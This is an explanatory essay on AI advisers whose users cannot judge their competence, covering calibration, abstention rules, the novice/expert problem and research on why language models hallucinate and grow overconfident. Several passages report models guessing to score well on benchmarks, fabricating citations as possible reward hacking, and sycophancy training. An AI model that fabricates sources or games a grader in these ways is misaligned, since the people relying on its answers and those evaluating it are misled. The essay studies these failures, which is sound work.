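# AI advisers in high-stakes expert roles when neither the system nor its users can judge its competence

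## What does it mean that neither the system nor its users can judge its competence?

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output a person uses to make a decision that would normally call for an expert. Most systems used this way are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and answer questions in fluent prose. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) describes health advice from such models as already widespread, and cites consumer reports from 2024 in which 62% to 74% of younger American adults used generative AI to manage their finances. People often turn to an AI adviser because no expert is available or affordable, so they have much to gain from good advice but are poorly placed to check it. If the adviser also gives no sign that a question is beyond its skill, a wrong answer can affect the decision without anyone noticing.

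Suppose a small town's waterworks has drawn on wells for decades and will soon switch to a river. The town's pipes contain lead solder, and the waterworks adds a phosphate that keeps the metal from dissolving. The manager asks an AI adviser whether the dose must change. Within seconds, the adviser explains the chemistry, shows a calculation, and wrongly concludes that the present dose will do because the two waters are almost equally acidic. The calculation leaves out chloride, which attacks the solder and is far more concentrated in the river. The adviser has answered dozens of questions about well water correctly and in the same tone, and the manager, who is not a chemist, notices nothing odd and keeps the dose. A consulting engineer would have caught the mistake, but would have charged a fee and taken three weeks.

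### Competence, confidence and abstention

Competence means how often an adviser is right on a given kind of case. Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds. The waterworks adviser might be right on 95% of questions about drinking water but only half of those about switching the supply to a river, and the manager could infer almost nothing about the second figure from the first. Human competence is uneven too, but people know roughly what each kind of expert is good at, so they don't ask a dentist about a heart valve. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, warn that general-purpose language models can foster an "illusion of universal competence" because they respond to questions on any subject.

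Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three forms of it in language models: the probabilities that the model computes for each successive piece of text, statements such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The three can conflict, and a user normally sees only the last two. An estimate that a system gives before it attempts the task is called advance confidence.

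An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds accuracy. An adviser that averages 90% confidence and gets 70% of its answers right is overconfident by 20 points. Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding ten points to every confidence score of a calibrated adviser would make it overconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

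Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong, because its user gets a warning. They attribute this advantage to calibration, but a model that gave 90% confidence to every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, and its users would get no warning of its errors. The better model also has discrimination, which a user who must decide about one answer at a time depends on heavily.

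Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to someone else. The fallback is whoever or whatever then decides the case, which may be a human expert, an older tool, or nobody. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes an abstaining system by its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Either number is misleading without the other. A system can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions, and a system that always abstains helps no one even though it makes no errors.

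*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to predict, distinguishes two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, perhaps because the same symptoms fit two diseases. A case is novel when it differs too much from anything in the training data, as the river question did for the waterworks adviser. Many models lack the information needed to detect novelty. A classifier that has learned only how features relate to labels has no record of which features were common in training, so its score can show that a case lies near the border between two labels but not that it lies far from all the training data.

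### Four combinations

A system knows its limits if its confidence falls, or it abstains, on the kinds of case where it is often wrong. This definition is functional and need not imply anything about an inner life. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take the same view when they count honesty about the limits of one's knowledge among the conditions for trusting an AI system. Likewise, users can judge a system's competence if they accept its right answers and stop its wrong ones. The system and its users can each meet or fail their condition, which gives four situations.

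| | User can tell a wrong answer | User cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser's confidence tracks its competence** | The warning or the user's check can stop the error | The warning can stop the error |
| **Adviser's confidence does not track it** | The user's check can stop the error | Nothing in the exchange stops the error |

If a water chemist had asked the question, they would have noticed that chloride was missing from the reply, however confident it sounded. If the reply had included a clear warning that the adviser was unreliable on changes of water source, the manager could have called the engineer without understanding any chemistry. Either safeguard is enough when it works, though the second depends on users heeding the warning and having an expert they can reach. In this case, both were missing. A lead test may reveal the error some months later, after people have drunk the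 water.

The safeguards are also matters of degree. If an adviser makes 77 errors, its warnings catch half of them, and the user catches half of the rest, about 19 get through. This assumes that the user is as alert to errors without a warning as to errors with one, which is doubtful. People tend to act on an answer that sounds sure and double-check one that sounds hesitant, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note from earlier experiments, so a missing warning can also stop the user from checking. A person and a system also move between cells of the table as the question changes. With the same adviser, the manager may be well able to catch a mistake in a pumping schedule but unable to catch one in the chemistry.

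Researchers who study how people use machine advice call the aim appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that these terms describe what people do, regardless of how much they trust the system. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The term implies that more checking would have helped. When neither the system nor its users can judge its competence, more checking would not help, at least if checking means rereading the answer more carefully. Users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can only adopt a blanket policy, such as accepting everything or refusing everything, and refusing everything loses all the good advice.

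### The novice and the expert

Philosophers studied the user's half of this problem long before AI advisers existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the question its modern form by asking whether a novice can be justified in trusting one of two putative experts over the other when they contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of his own in their field, or none he trusts enough to use, and will not become an expert before he must decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, and Goldman wanted to show that it need not always be.

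Much of the difficulty comes from what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot establish for himself. Statements the novice can establish are exoteric. An expert's argument consists largely of esoteric steps, and the novice can judge neither the steps nor how well they support the conclusion. The waterworks manager could have read the river's chloride level off a laboratory sheet, but the fact that chloride mattered was esoteric. A novice cannot notice that a premise is missing if he does not know the argument needs it.

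Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might still use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. An AI adviser weakens all five, some more than others.

A novice can at least watch how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, he may infer that the first knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quickness and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. They are even weaker evidence of a language model's competence. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models put fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, so fluency hardly varies with competence. Unlike Goldman's novice, the waterworks manager also had no second expert whose disagreement would have revealed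 that there was a question to settle.

Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second source helps a novice judge a claim. If source X asserts the claim and source Y agrees, Y's agreement should raise the novice's belief only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose X is four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1. If Y is just as reliable and reached its view independently, the odds become 16 to 1. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many such followers agree. They also stay there if Y echoes X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Someone who puts a question twice to one model, or to two models trained on much the same text, may be consulting such a follower.

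Credentials help people judge human experts partly because what training and exams show about a person carries over to related questions. An AI system's nearest equivalent is a test score, but a score in one domain may be a poor guide to competence in another. Marchal and colleagues therefore want agreed competence thresholds for each domain before wide deployment. Evidence about an expert's interests can help people detect bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But an adviser with no stake in the answer can still be ignorant.

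Goldman considers track records the novice's best evidence of expertise, because a novice can sometimes check a claim later that they couldn't check when it was made. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore verify the expertise of a forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things, or of a mechanic whose repairs work, without sharing it. This method requires that the person judging can see the outcomes, and see them soon enough. Goldman concedes that a novice often has no access to the record.

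The manager did have a track record to go on, but it misled him because dozens of good answers about wells were evidence only about wells. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's criteria cannot rescue a novice who is truly at a loss, because applying them well takes the expertise he lacks. For instance, he can't tell whether experts who agree are independent enough of one another unless he knows how much deference is healthy in their field. Levy concludes that the criteria only let people extend the trust they already have to new sources and claims, and that they lead to good choices only if that trust was well placed. The argument fits AI advisers closely, because it takes a chemist to tell whether a river question is similar enough to a well question for the record to carry over. A novice can still rely on a track record, as Goldman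 hoped, if someone competent has sorted the cases by kind and recorded how well the adviser did on each.

### Advice as a credence good

Economists study a related problem in credence goods, where the seller knows more about what the buyer needs than the buyer does. Buyers can judge an ordinary product by inspecting it or using it for a while, but a car owner whose engine runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the concept of credence goods to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note that the seller knows more before the purchase and often still does afterward. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classic examples.

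*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compares two definitions of a credence good from the literature. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but do observe how well off they end up. In the second, they know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food. Expert advice usually fits the first definition, but when harm is slow or has many possible causes, the user may not observe the outcome either.

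Users are also less likely to notice some errors than others. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish undertreatment, where the buyer gets too little and the problem remains, from overtreatment, where the problem is solved at needless expense. Buyers may discover undertreatment but seldom discover overtreatment. If the adviser had told the waterworks to triple its phosphate when a small increase would do, the lead tests would have come back clean and the manager would have counted the advice a success. A track record built from outcomes that users can see will therefore miss this kind of mistake. Sellers do seem to act differently when buyers know more. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative.

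The theory assumes that the seller knows what the buyer needs, and the danger is that he will lie about it. That assumption fails when an adviser cannot judge its own competence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in a footnote that experts may differ in their ability to diagnose, but set the matter aside. Work on AI has kept the assumption. Erlei treats the language model as an expert whose competence consumers cannot adequately evaluate, but gives every expert in the experiments, human or machine, a free diagnosis that is always correct. The later paper *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates markets with GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller, also assumes a better-informed seller. Warranties, or a rule that separates prescribing drugs from selling them, give such a seller reasons to be honest, but they do less when the seller has no correct diagnosis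 to report.

### A thousand cases

A good average can be very misleading. In a hypothetical example, an adviser handles 1,000 cases and attaches 95% confidence to every answer. It is right on 97% of the 900 familiar cases but only half of the 100 unfamiliar ones.

The adviser makes 27 errors on the familiar cases and 50 on the unfamiliar ones, so its overall accuracy is 92.3%. It is underconfident by 2 points on familiar cases and overconfident by 45 on unfamiliar ones, which are a tenth of the work but account for 50 of the 77 errors. Most people would still call the adviser nearly calibrated, because its average confidence exceeds its overall accuracy by only 2.7 points. Since its confidence never varies, its AUROC is 0.5.

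An adviser could easily remove the small gap of 2.7 points without getting any better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that the most common measure of miscalibration, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy, approaches zero if a model simply states its overall accuracy every time. An adviser that always gave 92.3% would score perfectly on this measure while treating both kinds of case alike. One that gave 97% on the familiar kind and 50% on the unfamiliar kind would also be calibrated, with an AUROC of about 0.80. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), distinguishes the two advisers. Lower is better, and the score is 0.071 for the constant adviser and 0.051 for the one that varies.

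Now add a human fallback who is right 85% of the time on either kind. The human makes 150 errors, nearly twice as many as the adviser, and on a count of errors the town should use the machine. But suppose an error on an unfamiliar case does ten times the harm of an error on a familiar one. Counting a familiar error as 1 gives these totals:

| Who decides | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | All errors | Cost |
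|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on every case | 27 | 50 | 77 | 527 |
| Human on every case | 135 | 15 | 150 | 285 |
| Adviser on familiar cases, human on unfamiliar | 27 | 15 | 42 | 177 |

The first two rows swap ranks if an error on an unfamiliar case does more than about 3.1 times as much harm as an error on a familiar one. The third row ranks above both at any ratio, but it requires a perfect signal of which cases are unfamiliar.

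Real signals are imperfect. Let a signal catch a share *s* of the unfamiliar cases and send them to the human, and let it falsely flag a share *f* of the familiar ones. An unfamiliar case costs 5 on average with the adviser (a half chance of an error worth 10) and 1.5 with the human, so each one caught saves 3.5, and catching all 100 saves 350. A familiar case costs 0.03 with the adviser and 0.15 with the human, so each false flag adds 0.12, and flagging all 900 adds 108. The total is

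cost = 527 − 350*s* + 108*f*.

To do better than the human alone, this must be below 285. If the signal falsely flags a tenth of familiar cases, it has to flag about 72% of the unfamiliar ones. Even with no false flags, it has to flag 69%. At 72%, the human sees only 162 cases instead of 1,000, so the arrangement might still be worth having for the labour it saves. A town that cannot find a human for 1,000 cases may find one for 162.

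The comparison depends on how good the fallback is. A fallback who is right on 70% of both kinds of case causes a total harm of 570, which is more than the adviser causes, even with its blind confidence. If people have no fallback and every case goes wrong without advice, the total is 1,900, so taking the adviser away from them would do far more harm than its errors do.

### When to answer and when to defer

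The example suggests a general rule for deciding case by case. Let a wrong answer cost *L*, let deferring cost *D*, and let a right answer cost nothing. If the probability that the answer is right is *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. That is less than *D* when

*p* > 1 − *D*/*L*.

So the adviser should answer only if its confidence exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the harm from deferring to the harm from an error. If deferring does a fifth as much harm as an error, the threshold is 80%. If it does a fiftieth as much, the threshold is 98%. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work. The rule does not require a precise probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Hendrickx and colleagues add that for a yes-or-no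 question, deferring is worth considering only if it does less than half as much harm as an error, because otherwise a coin toss would do no more harm on average than deferring.

Scoring a system with points gives the same threshold. Terven and colleagues give 1 − *t* points for a right answer, take away *t* for a wrong one and give nothing for an abstention, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is *p* − *t*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

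The cost of deferring includes the fallback's errors, the fee and the delay. In the thousand cases, the human errs 15% of the time, so deferring costs 0.15 × *L* and the threshold is 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar cases, however bad an error is. The stakes affect the threshold only when the human's time is also counted. If that time costs 0.1 per case, the threshold drops to 75% for familiar cases, where an error costs 1, but only to 84% for unfamiliar ones, where an error costs 10. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the cost of deferring vary from case to case.

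Chow's rule is optimal if *p* is the true probability. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it is not appropriate when confidence is only an estimate from data, which in practice it always is. They add that using a single threshold assumes confidence is equally well calibrated across the whole range of cases. Where calibration varies by region, separate thresholds can help, provided that something other than the faulty confidence score can show which region a case belongs to. A system must also act on the rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports tests in which language models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward for being right. A scoring rule supplies only an incentive and does not ensure that the model knows its chance of success, as Terven and colleagues acknowledge of their own rule.

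The adviser in the example could follow the rule exactly and gain nothing. Its confidence of 95% is above the 85% threshold, so it answers all 1,000 cases, at a cost of 527. If a cautious operator raised the threshold to 96%, the adviser would defer on all 1,000, at a cost of 285. No threshold lowers the cost to 177, because the adviser's confidence is the same for cases it gets right 97% of the time and cases it gets right half the time.

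## Why do language models sound sure when they lack the skill?

The waterworks adviser answered the question about the river as confidently as it had answered dozens about wells. Researchers have proposed several causes of this unvarying confidence, at different stages of a language model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training. They usually start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Throughout, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and tend to keep changes that raise its scores.

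### Marking that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student sitting an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Any guess that could be right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even a random date for a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

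They propose telling the model a threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *t*, which is the expected score under Terven and colleagues' rule. So under both rules, guessing beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the 2025 preprint's rule deducts 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for a wrong answer. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to two-thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance, it can expect −0.2 points and should abstain.

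Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which creates an incentive to guess. The tenth, in which a language model grades replies to real users, might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply with factual errors.

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how this affects a ranking. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, once without mentioning marking and once with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

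| Instruction | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Guess if unsure | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Guess if unsure | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors. With the note, GPT-5-mini abstained almost as rarely as o4-mini and scored slightly higher. The two models had similar knowledge, and the first ranking mostly reflected how often each guessed. With one point deducted for each error, o4-mini would have scored −56 points per 100 questions without the note, and GPT-5-mini −5.

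The arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that this incentive made today's models overconfident. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 work, described it as entirely theoretical in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for behaviour that such an incentive should produce. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. A model does this if it invents a citation and the marker counts sources without looking them up.

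Naboulsi put 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from successive stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Both results fit the incentive account. However, Naboulsi had predicted before collecting data that post-training would raise fabrication most where the pressure to fabricate was greatest, and it did not. The results also fit a more mundane explanation, that post-trained models follow instructions and so supply citations when someone asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes too.

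### Facts that appear only once

Marking can explain why a model guesses, but not why so many of its guesses are wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace the wrong answers to pretraining, and argue that they would arise even if every training document were free of errors.

Their proof links writing to a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them taken from true text and half of them random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can label as valid whatever scores above a cut-off. A model that sorts badly must be giving falsehoods too much probability or true statements too little, and in either case it will tend to write falsehoods. The exact result is

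error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

*V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the share of the model's output that scores above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because if the two shares differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration that applies to the model's probabilities for whole texts, not to any confidence it states to a user.

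No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so apart from lucky guesses, a model can get a birthday right only if it appeared in the training text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will need a birthday that did not appear there. If a botanist records 100 plants and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once, about a fifth of later plants will probably belong to new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The capitals of countries appear again and again, so the minimum error rate for them is close to zero.

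This floor holds only if the facts are arbitrary, the questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, and *δ* stays small. Errors in the training text would only raise it. The floor also applies only to base models. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers that said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but its *δ* would be large. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which this bound builds, does not distinguish true statements from false ones. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper connects the bound to real falsehoods by assuming that all the training text is valid.

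Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between one-off facts and errors. Models often invent references to books and articles, which fits the link less well because most real references appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The river question fits the theorem poorly too. Chloride's effect on solder follows regular chemistry, unlike an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. The question was hard because it was novel, which Kalai and colleagues call distribution shift. They list this among further causes of error but derive no separate lower bound on the errors it causes. The proof is therefore strong for isolated facts but applies only by analogy to missing skill.

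### Why the prose gives no warning

The same theory helps explain why wrong answers are so well written. Grammar, spelling and polite phrasing follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them thoroughly. One-off details have no pattern to learn, so a model can get them wrong and still write well.

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. In the 2026 paper, three popular assistants wrongly explained the abbreviation PGGB, one as a statistical term, one as an investment fund and one as a kind of group purchase. Someone who asked one of them once would have seen only a well-formed answer. A base model may spread its probability over hundreds of dates, but it prints only one, and the sentence looks the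 same as it would if the date were certain. These examples are illustrations, and neither paper measures how closely style follows accuracy.

### Training on what people prefer

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's confidence with its accuracy before and after post-training. Confidence was the probability the model gave to each answer option on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right. Afterwards the match was significantly worse, although the model's average score on a set of exams rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%.

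Human preferences are one plausible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their judgments pick up this bias. But the GPT-4 comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of training on human preferences. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) separated the stages and found that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration, while RLHF afterwards did little further harm. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) deliberately tried to worsen calibration by rewarding Qwen3-8B for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The model's calibration error rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

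Post-training as a whole also widens the gap between confidence and accuracy in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The gap, averaged across confidence bands, grew from about 6 points in the base models to 19 in the post-trained ones, and to 22 when the researchers used the chat format people normally use. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the same steps. The effect varied widely, with the gap growing from 6 points to 11 in the larger Llama model and from 6 to 42 in the smallest Gemma model.

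Some of this damage distorts the scale of the model's confidence, which is easier to repair than a loss of information. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a preference-trained model that looked very badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted its temperature, a single number that flattens all its probabilities. At their setting of 2.5, when there are two possible answers, a confidence of 99% becomes 86% and one of 95% becomes 76%. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the options, so the original probabilities already held useful information about which answers were doubtful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that correcting open models after preference training improved their calibration. Users who see only the text of an answer benefit from these corrections only if a developer builds them into what the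 user reads.

### Confidence in its own answers

In the six-model study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and a proposed answer, with the answer placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They measured confidence in three ways: as the probability the model gave to the word "true", as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

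On MMLU, all six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, whichever of the three methods was used to measure confidence. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Calibration error rose by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively, so the extra confidence was mostly unjustified. A model's confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, since only one is right. The average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they came from the model.

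The pattern also held, on average, for school mathematics problems, questions built around common misconceptions, and a version of MMLU without answer choices. Confidence rose by an average of 8 to 20 points in these tests. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, confidence on MMLU rose by 8, 11 and 22 points with the three methods.

These results are good evidence that attribution affects confidence, but the reason is less certain. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in whatever the user proposes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect treats having produced an answer as a sign that the answer is good, since otherwise it would have produced another. But their main experiment placed every option in the model's reply in turn, including options the model would not have chosen. It therefore shows the effect of labelling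 an answer as the model's own, but not how a model treats a conclusion it has reached itself. The tests without listed options are closer to ordinary use. When a manager asks the adviser "are you sure?", the question is about an answer in the adviser's own reply, where this study found confidence least informative.

### What developers measure

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that such problems persist because developers seldom measure them. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The GPT-4 report had done so three years earlier, but those for later releases did not. Outsiders cannot repeat the before-and-after comparison for most leading commercial models because they have neither the base model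 nor the developer's figures.

There is little technical reason for the omission. Calculating a calibration score requires only the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right, and most current benchmarks can supply both. Long free-form answers are harder to score because they may be partly right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. They also warn that poor calibration can spread because developers use models to grade other models and to write training text, which can pass one model's confident errors on to the next. Their position paper has no new experiments, and they call their review of nine reports an illustration, so it is better evidence of a gap in reporting than of the gap's effects.

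A calibration score would not be enough by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence. They would rather change the marking so that a model scores higher by withholding such answers. The two proposals are compatible, but both need graders that can recognise errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that language models used as graders often pass fluent falsehoods as correct, which would reward the answers the new marking is meant to discourage.

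### Would better scoring cure the problem?

If marking is the main cause, changing it should fix much of the problem. Kalai and colleagues tested part of this idea on four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added the marking rule to each SimpleQA question, with confidence thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, knowing the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

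The same experiment supports the more modest claim that better marking can change which safeguards are worth adopting, even if announcing a penalty does not make a model cautious enough. It tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

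Neither result settles what would happen if developers trained models under the new marking from the start, since all four models were trained under the old one. The change would probably solve only part of the problem. Real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a model that adjusts well to announced penalties may still have to guess how much an error matters to a waterworks.

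A penalty also affects only the kinds of question that the exam contains. Suppose the thousand hypothetical cases formed an exam with *t* = 0.75. The adviser that answers everything would, on average, gain 0.88 points per familiar case and lose 1 point per unfamiliar one, for a total of 692. A version that abstained on the 100 unfamiliar cases would score 792, so developers would have a clear reason to prefer it. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were unfamiliar, the totals would be about 861 and 871. Developers could easily overlook that difference, and a town about to change its water source would then get the adviser that never abstains.

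## How well do current models know what they cannot do?

The waterworks adviser could have warned the manager by putting a low probability on its answer, declining to answer, or estimating before it started that the question was beyond its skill. Researchers test these three abilities separately, and a good result on one is only weak evidence about the others. A model might state sensible probabilities and still answer every question, or decline many factual questions and still attempt software repairs that it will probably get wrong.

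### Stating a probability

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on dozens of subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard shows how often each model is right and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. For each question, the model must give an answer and its confidence as a percentage. Scale Labs groups the answers by confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then combines the gaps into a calibration error using a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

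When the exam came out in early 2025, the models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%, so they were nearly certain of answers that were nearly always wrong. In November 2026 the two top-ranked entries had calibration errors of 39 and 20 points. Some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error about equal to its share of wrong answers, so its error would fall as it got more questions right, even though its confidence would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The last column of this table gives the error that 100% confidence in every answer would produce.

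| Place on the leaderboard | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error under blanket certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2nd | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3rd | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| 20th | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| 55th (last) | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |

The leader's calibration error is only 6 points lower than it would be if the model had reported 100% confidence in every answer. The third entry's is only 3 points lower, but the second entry's is 34 points lower. The second entry's average confidence was at most about 67%, because this kind of calibration error is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. The second and third entries get almost the same share of questions right, so accuracy cannot explain why the second has an error of 20 and the third 51. An entry that gets only a fifth of the questions right has the second-lowest error on the leaderboard, 34.

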